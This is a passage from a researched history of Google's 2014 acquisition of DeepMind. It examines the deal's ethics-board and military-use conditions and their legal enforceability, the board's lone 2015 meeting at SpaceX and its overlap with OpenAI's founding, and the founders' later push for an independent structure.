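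Only that one anonymous source supports the extension. If it is right, for about seven years the founders had a personal financial reason to stay. The share of Hassabis's money that depended on his staying is not public, but half of his holding would have been worth about $60 million at Hodson's price. Hodson thought money mattered to Hassabis only as far as it helped his research, but the researchers most likely to leave with him had earn-outs of their own.

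Despite the earn-outs, three AI engineers left in the first weeks of 2019, and Ben Laurie, a well-known security engineer, returned to Google. Hodson considered even this small number of departures unusual, and attributed DeepMind's low turnover to the work as well as the pay.

### Why no regulator stepped in

No competition authority is known to have reviewed the purchase, mainly because merger rules in Europe and Britain depend largely on turnover, and DeepMind had none. The European Commission examines a merger only if at least two of the companies involved have substantial turnover in the European Union. In Britain, the authorities could intervene if the target had UK turnover of more than £70 million, or if the merger increased the two companies' combined share of some product or service to a quarter or more. With no sales, DeepMind failed the first test and probably could not have met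 the second.

Google also did not have to notify the British competition authority of the deal. The Legal 500 describes the British system as one of the few in the world in which notification is voluntary and companies can complete a merger without waiting for approval.

Under American law, by contrast, whether a deal must be reported depends first on its value, and $400 million was well above the threshold. But the law exempts purchases of foreign companies with few assets or sales in the United States. DeepMind's staff and offices were in London, so the exemption very probably applied.

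In June 2013, Google bought Waze, a navigation app, for $969 million. Regulators did review that deal, and approved it. Waze had millions of users and competed with Google Maps, so regulators could assess how combining the two would affect drivers. DeepMind, by contrast, had a research programme, and any harm to competition was years away and depended on the research succeeding.

Regulators later came to think they had let too many such deals through. *Appendix F*, part of a proposal by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) for new powers, refers to "widely-held concerns about historic under-enforcement against digital mergers". An article on the legal website Mondaq puts the number of acquisitions by Alphabet between 2015 and 2023 at 87 and raises the question of whether turnover tests are still fit for purpose. The British test did not catch Google's partnership with Anthropic,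 and the CMA ended its inquiry into the partnership in November 2024. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the partnership met no other threshold.

Google would probably have to report a purchase like DeepMind today. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that Britain now requires companies with "strategic market status" to report mergers, and that the CMA gave Google that status in October 2025.

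A competition review in 2014 might also have affected the founders' conditions. The European Commission cleared Google's purchase of Fitbit in 2020 only after Google accepted remedies, which are promises that a public authority can enforce. No public authority could enforce Google's promises to DeepMind. But competition officials assess whether a merger will hurt customers or rivals, so they would have had little reason to demand an ethics board or a ban on weapons.

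## The conditions agreed in January 2014

Google did not mention an ethics board when it confirmed it was buying DeepMind. The board became public through the leak to The Information, and it is the only condition in the first news reports. The others came out over the following years, mostly from DeepMind. In January 2015 Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy that the terms of the acquisition ruled out military or intelligence use of any technology from DeepMind. In 2019 Hodson described DeepMind's separate status and the contract behind the board. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, a TIME interview from April 2025, mentions the military pledge, which Google had by then dropped.

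| Condition | Early source | Later source | Closest available wording | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety board, including founders and outsiders | The Information, 2014 (two anonymous insiders) | Hodson, 2019 (two anonymous insiders) | A board "to ensure the artificial intelligence technology isn't abused" | Number of seats, voting rules, who chose the members |
| No military use | Hassabis, 2015 (participant) | TIME, 2025 (no source given) | "never be used for military or weapons purposes" | Definition of military use |
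| No surveillance use | Hassabis, 2015 (participant) | None as direct | No intelligence use | Whether it covered police forces and companies |
| Base in London | Hodson, 2019 (no source given) | tianpan.co's summary of Mallaby, 2026 | Hassabis "has always insisted that DeepMind remain in London" | Whether Google promised it in writing, and for how long |
| Operation as a separate unit | Hodson, 2019 (no source given) | tianpan.co's summary of Mallaby, 2026 | "a separate entity from its new parent" | Control of budget, hiring and senior appointments |

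Journalists chose most of this wording, sometimes to paraphrase a source who was presumably paraphrasing a document. None of it comes from the contract, so small differences between the phrases may mean nothing.

### A board inside Google, or between two companies

The 2014 reports disagree about whose ethics board it would be. SlashGear's *Google's acquisition of AI startup DeepMind reportedly leads to ethics board plans* says that DeepMind had pushed for the board, which would decide what Google could do with the acquired technology. Early coverage also used the name "DeepMind-Google ethics board", which sounds like a body shared by the two companies. Currier (2014), in *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction*, quotes a Huffington Post article that treated the board as Google's own and expected it to consider the AI projects Google pursued. Popular Science's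 *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reported that the deal required Google to create an ethics board "for the project", though the writer had "no idea" what that meant.

These reports were hardly independent of one another. SlashGear and a news story preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to articles, both relied on the two insiders who had spoken to The Information. Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority* quotes the strongest version, from Ars Technica, in which the board could decide how Google was allowed to use AI research. Ars Technica was probably expanding on the same leak, so the disagreement is weak evidence about the contract. It still matters whether the contract promised a board, because Google would then have needed the other side's consent to abolish it.

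Hassabis later described the board as being inside Google. 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* drew on a 2014 profile of him, and he told the BBC, in *Google's Demis Hassabis*, that Google was setting up a committee to look at his company's work. In January 2016 he called it "an internal board", according to The Guardian. Tallinn, the early investor, told the same newspaper that Google had promised a "neutral" board to "oversee and consult DeepMind's future operations", though he had not taken part in the negotiations. A board can be both internal and neutral if outsiders sit on it and keep its business confidential. Most likely, Google hosted the board, the board oversaw DeepMind, and a contract between the two companies required it.

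The evidence that outsiders were to have seats on the board is weaker than many later accounts imply. A magazine article excerpted in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (pbokelly, 2016) described the members as philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople. Google employs many lawyers and businesspeople, so the members may not have come from outside. Hassabis also said he was trying to set up a similar external board for several companies, so by "internal" he may only have meant a board that served Google alone. A DeepMind spokesperson later told The Guardian that it was "crucial" to bring in independent experts from outside AI. This supports the idea of outside members, but the spokesperson described an aim and did not mention a contractual duty.

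A source close to both companies told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. Nobody has reported how many seats there were. Three founders could outvote everyone else on a board of five but would need allies on a board of nine, so the value of the arrangement to DeepMind could depend on the number of seats.

Observers in 2014 also had different ideas of what an ethics board was for. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, said that such a board "should merely raise the potential issues" that software designers might overlook, according to Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*. He and Evan Selinger, another philosopher, asked in IEET's *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what had worried DeepMind enough to insist on a board. Hassabis described the board to Levy as an independent advisory committee. Google could ignore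 an advisory committee's advice, so this description is hard to reconcile with what Hodson reported four years later.

### Limits on use

Hassabis told Levy that the ban on military and intelligence use was part of the acquisition terms and had nothing to do with the board. If so, the ban applied from the first day, whether or not the board ever met. The ban did not address accidents, for which the founders needed the board. Hassabis told the BBC that he worried less about people "intentionally building systems to control weapons" than about "something you might have missed". Tallinn, by contrast, named an arms race in autonomous weapons as one of his great concerns.

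The founders and Google may both have been thinking of government spying on Google when they agreed to rule out intelligence work. In October 2013, during the negotiations, the Washington Post reported that American and British spies had been tapping the links between Google's data centres. Google was furious, and keeping DeepMind's technology away from intelligence agencies would have been an easy promise to make that winter. This is a guess about motive, but it would help explain why nobody has described a fight over the clause.

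Later accounts use the word "surveillance", which covers more than "intelligence". A spy agency that reads private messages is doing both. A police force that searches for faces in a crowd is carrying out surveillance, but a lawyer could argue that it is not gathering intelligence. Google also tracks its own users' behaviour to sell advertising, but it is very unlikely that it promised to keep DeepMind's programs out of its main business, so the clause was probably about governments.

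The word "military" is no easier to apply. An army could use a DeepMind program to guide a missile, translate a captured letter or schedule dental appointments. TIME's phrase, "military or weapons purposes", seems to cover all three, because it treats weapons as only part of the ban. DeepMind's algorithms for cooling Google's data centres present a harder case, because Google rents out computers in those centres. If a defence ministry rented some of them, DeepMind's technology would be helping to run a military system, even though no one at DeepMind had worked on a military project. A well-drafted clause would have said whether such indirect use counted. Google now sells DeepMind's AI to armed forces, and Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a "bruising internal fight" over defence contracts.

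### London and separate status

The remaining two conditions have the weakest sources. Hodson wrote that Hassabis had always insisted on staying in London, and tianpan.co's summary of Mallaby lists autonomy there among the founders' non-negotiable demands. These demands don't prove that the contract included either condition. Google might have agreed informally, since it had no obvious reason to move fifty researchers who wanted to stay. Even a written promise would have given limited protection, because Google could keep a London office open indefinitely while people in California made the decisions.

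The first reports seem to contradict the idea of a separate DeepMind. Within about a week of the sale, Re/code wrote that DeepMind's staff would work with Google's search group, then known as Knowledge, and closely with a team under Jeff Dean, the engineer who had inspected DeepMind's code in December. Sterling, in *DeepMind Buy Another Google "Moonshot" Of Sorts*, repeated this and imagined Google using the technology in its advertising, phones and self-driving cars. Hodson later wrote that DeepMind would have Google's cash and computing power "without losing control".

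The two accounts can both be true, because a separate company can still work for its parent. DeepMind Technologies Limited remained a company with its own books, and by Hodson's figures it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017. But this separate status gave the founders no power, because Google's appointees had replaced them as directors at the sale. Any independence DeepMind had after that must have come from a contract, Page's goodwill, or Google's fear of losing the staff.

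DeepMind also needed Google's money. It lost £282 million in 2017, and an owner that covers such losses can get its way by threatening to stop. Suleyman had asked about computing power and headcount before he would discuss price, but nobody has published a clause that committed Google to a budget. Without such a clause, Google could have closed the laboratory without breaking any promise about ethics or independence.

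### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Hodson's most important discovery was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to a person familiar with the transaction, Google and DeepMind signed it in the year leading up to the acquisition. Senior barristers in London drafted it. In England, solicitors usually draft commercial contracts, while barristers advise on difficult points of law and argue in court. The choice of barristers suggests that at least one side wanted to know how a judge would read the agreement, but it does not show that the agreement would have held up in court.

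As Hodson described it, the agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and put DeepMind's core AGI technology, "whenever it may be created", under the control of the ethics and safety board. Google would own DeepMind but lack the control that a buyer ordinarily gets over a company's most important technology.

The clause covered something that did not yet exist, which English law allows within limits. In *Tailby v Official Receiver* (1888), the House of Lords held that a person can assign future property, provided that it can be identified when it comes into existence. A court can easily identify next year's unpaid invoices, but it would have much more trouble with "core AGI technology", if the contract used those words, because researchers disagree about what AGI is and the parts of such a system would probably arrive years apart.

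This account depends on one anonymous source, who told Hodson that the agreement existed and gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its most dangerous technology. Hodson's second source confirmed only that the founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement but did not deny that it existed. It replied that ethics oversight had been "a priority for us from the earliest days". DeepMind might well have corrected a false story on this scale to protect its reputation, but it could also have let the story stand because it liked it. Someone on DeepMind's side would have had an obvious reason to describe the protection as solid in early 2019, when the founders were concerned about how much independence they would keep.

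The agreement is easier to reconcile with Hassabis's "advisory committee" if the board advised on DeepMind's ordinary research and acquired binding control only over AGI, as it might have. This is inference, but Suleyman gave it some support in a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*. He said that the members of an outside advisory council Google announced in 2019 had no legal power to block a technology and depended on what the company showed them, yet he called the council "a first step towards real outside scrutiny". That description would be strange if outsiders already had a working veto over DeepMind's research, but it makes sense if the 2014 agreement covered only AGI and left everything DeepMind was actually building outside the board's control.

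Such a limit would also explain how Google could take over DeepMind's health division in 2018 without any reported breach of the agreement. The division's app, which warned doctors about deteriorating patients, was not core AGI technology.

### Google's directors

Google's directors had to approve the purchase. Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, has described having to persuade them to accept a deal that reduced their control over what they were buying. His account is valuable evidence because he is a named participant from Google's side. If the ethics and safety board had had no real power, he would have had nothing awkward to explain to the directors. His account does not prove that the agreement would have held up in court, but it makes the agreement harder to dismiss as a story DeepMind told about itself.

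The directors probably accepted the conditions partly because Page wanted DeepMind, and he and Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, together held more than half of the shareholders' votes. Even the highest reported price was only about 1% of the nearly $59 billion in cash and securities that Google held at the end of 2013. Facebook was the likely buyer if Google refused, and the directors probably thought AGI was too distant for the loss of control to matter soon.

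The conditions had little precedent. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who wrote about the dangers of superintelligent AI, told The Guardian that he could not think of another case in which a small group had sold itself to a large company and set up a mechanism to make sure the buyer used its inventions safely. Companies often accept limits on how they use what they buy. A firm that acquires a newspaper may promise to leave the editor alone, and one that licenses a patent may agree to use it only in certain products. Those buyers know what they are agreeing to limit, whereas Google's directors were accepting rules about a technology that nobody could describe precisely. This probably made the rules easier to accept and harder to enforce.

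### Who could have gone to court

Hodson wrote that "both parties" signed the agreement, which most naturally means Google and DeepMind. If nobody else was a party, Google controlled both sides of the contract from the day of the sale, and no one independent of Google could have sued.

The drafters could have avoided this by making the founders parties in their own right. If English law governed the agreement, as the use of London barristers suggests, they could also have relied on the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, which lets a person who has not signed a contract enforce a term written for that person's benefit. They could have given the outside members of the ethics and safety board such a right. But the Act allows the parties to exclude it, and many commercial contracts routinely do. Nobody has reported whether the barristers used either method.

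If Hassabis did have the right to sue, he would have needed an injunction, which is a court order to stop. Courts usually compensate claimants for their own financial loss, and Hassabis would have lost no money if Google had sold DeepMind's technology to an army. English courts grant injunctions fairly readily when someone has clearly promised not to do a particular thing, so the ban on military use was in principle one of the more enforceable conditions.

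The promises that required Google to keep doing something were harder to enforce. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket chain to keep a loss-making shop open, even though its lease clearly required it to, because judges did not want to supervise the running of a business. A court might have been just as reluctant to make Google maintain a laboratory in London or cooperate in good faith with a committee. DeepMind could have won such a case and received only damages, which Google could easily afford.

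The founders could instead have resigned or complained in public. Hodson thought the staff's loyalty to Hassabis gave him considerable power over Google. Threatening to resign would have been quicker than suing, but resigning would have been expensive for anyone whose earn-out had years to run. A public complaint would have been difficult because the terms were secret. Customers, journalists and most of DeepMind's employees could not accuse Google of breaking a clause they had never seen.

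### What the terms applied to

Reports disagree on whether the conditions bound all of Google. Mind Matters (2019) quotes a Forbes article that says the founders required an internal ethics board "to oversee AI work across all divisions". The Huffington Post had assumed something similar in 2014. But Tallinn described the conditions as applying to DeepMind's operations, TIME to its AI, Hodson to its core AGI technology, and Hassabis, who had more reason than anyone to know, to technology coming out of DeepMind. The narrower reading, that the conditions covered only DeepMind's technology, has much better support. One would also expect it, because DeepMind was selling its own inventions and had no claim on Google's.

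On that reading, Google kept a great deal of freedom. Jeff Dean's researchers could have tried to build AGI in California without consulting the board, and another part of Google could have worked for the Pentagon. The founders feared a badly controlled AGI no matter which laboratory built it, so a board that could inspect only one of Google's laboratories offered partial protection even if it worked perfectly.

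The boundary was also likely to become unclear. A method that DeepMind published became available to anyone, including Google's other teams, and no contract between the two companies could reverse that. If DeepMind and another Google group wrote a program together, the lawyers would have had to decide whose technology it was. Changes of ownership raised a similar problem, because a contract does not ordinarily bind a company that has not signed it. The drafters therefore needed to cover future parent and sister companies, such as Alphabet, which Google created as its parent in 2015. They may have done so, since lawyers often do.

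Neither Hodson nor anyone else has reported who would have decided that AGI had arrived, and the 2014 agreement may have left the question open. A board with that power could have taken control early, perhaps when a system was only close to AGI, while Google, if its consent was required, could have kept control for years by insisting that each new system fell short. Legg's formal measure of intelligence would not have helped, because it contains no threshold for general intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft faced the same problem because their contract excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use. At first OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI, but in October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such decision.

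### Changing the terms

The parties to a contract can usually change it if they all agree. If only Google and DeepMind had signed, Google could have arranged for both to agree. If the founders had also signed, Google would have needed to persuade them. It could have done so without breaching the contract, by offering larger budgets, more computers or a better structure in exchange for giving up the old terms. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 post about Google's agreement to let the US military use its models, says that Hassabis sold DeepMind "on condition that something like this would not happen". That fairly describes the 2014 pledge, but whether Google was still legally bound by it in 2026 depends on what Hassabis and his co-founders had agreed to in the meantime.

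Outside members with rights under the 1999 Act would have been better placed to object. Once they had accepted the benefit of a term, the companies could not have removed it without their consent, unless the contract allowed it. Investors such as Tallinn, who had sold their shares partly because of Google's promise, probably had no such protection. They could not have voted on an amendment, and Google and the founders would have had no duty to tell them about it.

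## The ethics and safety board, 2014 to 2017

The only known meeting of the ethics and safety board took place on 14 August 2015, nearly nineteen months after Google bought DeepMind. Elon Musk, who had tried to buy DeepMind himself, hosted it at his rocket company, SpaceX. Within four months, Musk and another attendee were backing a rival laboratory, OpenAI. Google and DeepMind have never published a list of the board's members.

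### Questions about the members

In June 2015 Suleyman refused to say who sat on the board, how Google chose the members or what powers they would have. *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* (Mizroch, 2015) quotes him as promising, "We will make it public in due course." When Mizroch asked why the names were secret, Suleyman replied, "That's what I said to Larry [Page]," and said he completely agreed. He added, "Fundamentally we remain a corporation."

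Suleyman seems to have argued with Page for openness and lost. In December 2016 he was still saying he wanted to disclose the names but had not done so, according to Nature World News (2016). He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he had spent a huge amount of his ten years at DeepMind trying to build in outside oversight, and that "naturally, power doesn't want that". But he may have had little to disclose in June 2015, because the board would not meet for another two months. He told Mizroch that Google was hiring philosophers, lawyers and economists to work on the ethics of AI, and had three or four so far.

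The Guardian asked Google and DeepMind about the board several times between the sale and January 2017, and got one on-the-record answer, from Hassabis in January 2016 at a press conference about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he said. He added that the board was mainly educating its members about the issues, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened.

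Hassabis's description was generous, because by then five months had passed since the SpaceX meeting and two of its attendees had spent the previous month promoting a competitor. The board may have met again without anyone outside hearing of it, in which case Hassabis was being discreet. A year later The Guardian asked whether DeepMind stood by his answer. A spokesperson said that the company was bringing in experts from outside AI, which required "a big investment of time". DeepMind would not confirm that the board had ever officially met.

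Hassabis gave confidentiality as the reason for saying so little. That is a good reason to keep the minutes private, since the board has to discuss unpublished research, but not to hide the members' names, which reveal nothing about that research. Lucid.AI, a small Texan company, had named all six members of its ethics board. Google had recently set up an advisory council on the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some search results about themselves removed, and had published the council's membership and opened its meetings to the public.

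Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher, defended the delay to The Guardian, saying that the board was meant for long-term questions, so it was more important to do it well than quickly. He was right that nothing DeepMind had built by 2017 needed a board to contain it. But because of the secrecy, nobody outside could tell whether the board was working slowly or had stopped working. If the members' names had been public, reporters could have asked them when they had last met.

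DeepMind was more open about a separate panel that it set up in 2016 to review its health projects with British hospitals. It published the members' names, among them Richard Horton, the editor of the Lancet. The panel first met that June and planned to meet four times a year and issue an annual statement. Suleyman said that its members would be unpaid and free to criticise DeepMind in public. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, thought its freedom to speak made it more radical than Bracken thought. The panel was public but lacked the control over the technology that the unpublicised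 ethics and safety board had on paper, if Hodson's source was right.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The date of the SpaceX meeting comes from Metz and colleagues, who spoke to three people familiar with it. They describe a conference room just outside Musk's office, with a window overlooking the rocket factory. Isaacson lists Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and "a few others" as attending, and says Musk was a member of the group. Later accounts add Kent Walker, then Google's general counsel, and DeepMind's other two founders.

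If those were all the members, the board had three people from Google, three from DeepMind and two outsiders, close to the 3-3-3 board that DeepMind would later propose. But some of the people at the meeting may not have been members, and Google may have sent Walker only as its lawyer. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders had asked for a board of technologists and ethicists, but none of the people named was an ethicist. The two outsiders were rich technology investors, and Musk had been a shareholder in DeepMind until the sale.

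Hassabis wanted Musk on the board even though Musk had tried to stop the sale. Musk took the danger of AGI more seriously than almost anyone with comparable money, and a seat might keep him from starting the kind of rival project that Hassabis wanted to avoid. This is a guess about Hassabis's reasons.

Less is known about what people said at the meeting. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Musk and Hoffman "listened to DeepMind's plans", and Hassabis described the board's early work as education. The meeting was therefore probably a briefing followed by discussion. Nobody has reported a vote, a rule or a limit on DeepMind's research. A first meeting might reasonably end without a decision, particularly when the technology the board was supposed to control did not exist.

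Page and Musk would have found it hard to agree on precautions. They had quarreled at Musk's birthday party only about a month earlier. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still agree on precautions, but that is much harder when one of them doubts that the outcome would be a disaster. Page had that doubt, and he was the person at Google whose support DeepMind most needed.

Neither Metz and colleagues nor Isaacson describes another quarrel at SpaceX. Metz and colleagues say that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party, but Musk puts the break later. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that Page "felt betrayed" when Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, to OpenAI, and refused to see him after that. Sutskever left Google at the end of 2015, so if Musk's memory is right, Page was still willing to see him in August.

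Isaacson calls the group a "safety council", says that the SpaceX meeting was its "first and only" one, and reports that Musk dismissed it with an obscenity. In his account, Musk's disappointment led him to hold a series of dinners on how to counter Google, then to lobby President Obama, and finally to found OpenAI with Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator, a company that funds startups. But Isaacson dates the talk with Obama to May 2015, so this order cannot be right if the meeting took place that August. Three sources support the August date, and it is probably correct. If so, Musk was already working against Google when he welcomed its executives to SpaceX.

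### A rival on the board

Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI confirm this. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message of 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator might start a project. By 24 June he had a plan for a laboratory, with ideas about recruitment and a public letter calling for regulation, and Musk replied the same day, "Agree on all".

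Seven weeks before the SpaceX meeting, Musk had approved in writing the outline of a competitor to DeepMind. There is no sign that he told Hassabis or Page. Perhaps he thought the plan too vague to mention. Some weeks after the party, he dined with Altman and several researchers at the Rosewood, a hotel in Silicon Valley. Metz and colleagues trace OpenAI's founding to that dinner, which must have taken place at nearly the same time as the SpaceX meeting.

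In the autumn Musk and Altman designed an oversight body of their own. Techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026), a summary of the court exhibits, describes an October email in which Altman proposed that he and Musk be the first two members of a "Safety Board", with up to three more to follow. The board would hold a "second key" for releasing technology. In a 20 November email that OpenAI has since published, Altman proposed a slightly different arrangement, in which the laboratory would need the consent of its ordinary board of directors before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. This requirement would be written into both the bylaws and the researchers' employment contracts.

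The idea closely resembles what DeepMind's founders had asked Google for, but Musk may not have taken it from them, since a release veto is an obvious thing for someone who fears AGI to want. By late 2015 he was preparing to hold a veto at another laboratory while, as far as anyone has reported, he still belonged to the body meant to oversee DeepMind.

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* (Lashinsky, 2015) named Musk and Hoffman, two outside members of DeepMind's board, as backers. They could hardly remain on the board. Its members had to see DeepMind's unpublished work to oversee it, and Musk and Hoffman now had an interest in a competitor that was trying to hire the same researchers. The conflict would have grown with time. If the board was to control DeepMind's AGI technology, Musk would have had a say in whether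 DeepMind could use its most valuable invention, and OpenAI would have gained from every delay.

This conflict was harder than most to resolve by replacing the member, because the people best able to judge plans for AGI were also the people best able to build or fund a rival. By January 2017, DeepMind was seeking experts from outside AI. They would be less likely to compete, but they would depend on DeepMind to teach them the subject, and DeepMind's spokesperson gave this teaching as the reason for the delay.

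Google also gained an argument against having any outsiders on the board. An executive who disliked the board could now point out that DeepMind had briefed two independent members and both had gone on to support a competitor. No document shows anyone at Google making this argument, but the founders would have found it hard to answer.

### What Musk could have learned

Mallaby makes a stronger accusation in a passage that the LessWrong *Book review* quotes, writing that Musk and Hoffman were invited in good faith, sat through the meeting, "and then used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. The passage explains why Hassabis was angry, so it is good evidence of what he believed, but it does not identify anything that Musk or Hoffman heard and then used.

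The emails count against the simplest version of the charge, that the briefing gave Musk the idea of a rival laboratory, because he already had the idea. But they make his conduct look worse in another way, since he had agreed to help start a competitor before DeepMind's founders began to speak. If he had decided to compete only after hearing their plans, he might have attended the briefing in good faith.

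He might have learned how fast DeepMind was moving, which would have made OpenAI seem more urgent. He is less likely to have learned technical secrets. DeepMind had published its Atari method in 2013, and OpenAI could draw on that for its early work on programs that learn by playing games. Sutskever was a much better source of expertise than any briefing. He had worked on AlphaGo while at Google and co-wrote the January 2016 paper that described it. OpenAI offered him a salary of $1.9 million, according to Fortune.

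Musk may have come away mainly with an impression of Hassabis's ambitions. In February 2016 he wrote to his OpenAI colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The latter phrase is a hostile summary of Hassabis's belief in a single leading project. Musk could have heard about that belief at SpaceX, but he had known Hassabis since 2012 and had plenty of other chances to hear about it.

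Musk says he acted because of Page. He says he told Page that there would have been no need for a "countervailing force" if Page had not been "so cavalier about AI safety". Fortune (2026) reported that at the 2026 trial he blamed the "specieist" insult. He testified for more than seven hours and cast his lawsuit as a defence of charitable giving, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). His case benefited from showing that OpenAI began from principle. The timing only partly supports him. Altman proposed the laboratory in May and the better evidence places the quarrel in July, so the insult may have hardened Musk's resolve but did not start the plan.

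The case against Hoffman is weaker. He gave money to OpenAI, but no published email shows him planning to before the August meeting. In 2022 he co-founded the AI company Inflection with Suleyman, one of the people supposedly double-crossed, so presumably Suleyman had either forgiven him or never seen the matter as Hassabis did.

Nobody has said whether the guests at SpaceX signed confidentiality agreements. Google is not known to have taken legal action against either man, and it would have had trouble showing a court what they had taken.

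### One board or two?

In Isaacson's account, the council met once and then ended. Yet Hodson, writing in 2019, described an ethics board that still had legal power over DeepMind's future AGI under the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The two may not have been the same body.

Metz and colleagues call the SpaceX gathering the first meeting of the board that the founders had insisted on when they sold the company. The founders' presence there is consistent with this, since one of Hodson's sources said that all three sat on the board. Isaacson's phrase "safety council" does little to settle whether it was the same board, because he was writing a biography of Musk and may have used whatever name Musk remembered.

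In January 2016, however, Hassabis spoke of the board as still active and "internal", an odd word for a group that had included Musk and Hoffman. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) says that the board was convened in early 2016. That date probably comes from misreading Hassabis's remark, since he said only that the board had been convened by then. But it could be right if Google and DeepMind had formed a new group of their own executives, and perhaps a few advisers, after Musk's departure.

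The accounts are easiest to reconcile if the agreement created one board whose membership changed. A contract can give powers to a committee without naming its members, and the committee keeps those powers even if two members leave or nobody calls a meeting. Hodson's source could then be right that the board had legal control over AGI in 2019, and Isaacson could be right that the people who met at SpaceX never met again. In practice, the board could do little with that control until someone filled the empty seats and called a meeting.

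Suleyman's later work suggests that the 2014 board was not meeting regularly with independent members. He told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues spent two years setting up the outside advisory council that Google announced in 2019, so they must have begun in about 2017. He called that council "the Google ethics board", as though there were no other. He would have had less reason to start again with a weaker board if the first had been meeting in this way.

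### DeepMind Ethics & Society

In October 2017 DeepMind announced a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society. Two employees, Verity Harding and Sean Legassick, led it, and DeepMind named six outside fellows to advise them, including Bostrom and the economist Jeffrey Sachs. The unit was to study how AI affects society, including questions of privacy, fairness, jobs and who is accountable when an automated system does harm. It later worked with the Royal Society of Arts in London on a citizens' jury, in which members of the public heard evidence about automated decisions and gave their views.

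Some readers mistook the unit for the long-awaited board, and the press had to correct them. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* pointed out that one was still secret. On the day of the launch, Suleyman told Wired UK that the internal board dealt with AGI, which he thought was 10 to 30 years away. He had made a similar distinction in 2015, when he told Mizroch that talk of existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". The new unit took up the issues he considered core, while the board kept those that had led the founders to ask for it in 2014.

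The unit could not have done the board's job even if DeepMind had given it AGI to study. Its staff worked for DeepMind, and its fellows were advisers. They could publish a paper arguing that a system was dangerous, but nobody has reported that they could stop DeepMind from building it or Google from using it. DeepMind had also joined Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft in the Partnership on AI, an industry body founded in 2016. Suleyman said then that it would complement the internal board without replacing it. A year later, Quartz judged that the partnership had done little.

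One advantage the unit had over the board was that people knew who its members were. Bostrom, who had defended the board's secrecy that January, was now a named ethics adviser to DeepMind, and reporters could ask him about the fellows' work.

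## The attempt to win a new legal structure, 2015 to 2021

DeepMind's founders tried to change who controlled the company, in an effort they called Project Mario, while reporters were asking who sat on the ethics and safety board. The project began in 2015 with a suggestion from Google's negotiator and ended in April 2021, when Hassabis told his staff on a video call that it had failed.

Two journalists have told most of the story. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* gives the fullest account of the negotiations. Parmy Olson broke the news of their failure in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021, and later wrote *Supremacy*, a book about Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Neither company has published any of the drafts, but DeepMind acknowledged in a statement to The Verge that it had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" (*DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong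 bid to win more independence from Google*, 2021). The talks certainly took place, but it is less certain what Google agreed to and how firmly.

### A company under Alphabet

When Google created Alphabet in 2015, several smaller businesses, including the ageing-research company Calico, became Google's sister companies. Don Harrison, who had negotiated the purchase of DeepMind, suggested that DeepMind could also become a separate company under Alphabet. The plan included a 3-3-3 board, with three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

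Harrison may have suggested the move partly as a convenient change to the accounts. Alphabet was about to start reporting the losses of its experimental companies separately from Google's profits, and DeepMind was experimental and lost money. The founders saw the move as a chance to get the outside control that the ethics and safety board had not given them.

A majority on the nine-member board was five votes, so Alphabet's three directors would have needed two of the three independents to force DeepMind to hand over a dangerous system, and Hassabis and his colleagues would have needed two to refuse. The founders were therefore willing to let outsiders overrule them, which makes it easier to believe that they wanted oversight as well as freedom. Much would have depended on who chose the independents, because Alphabet would have had six votes if it had appointed all three.

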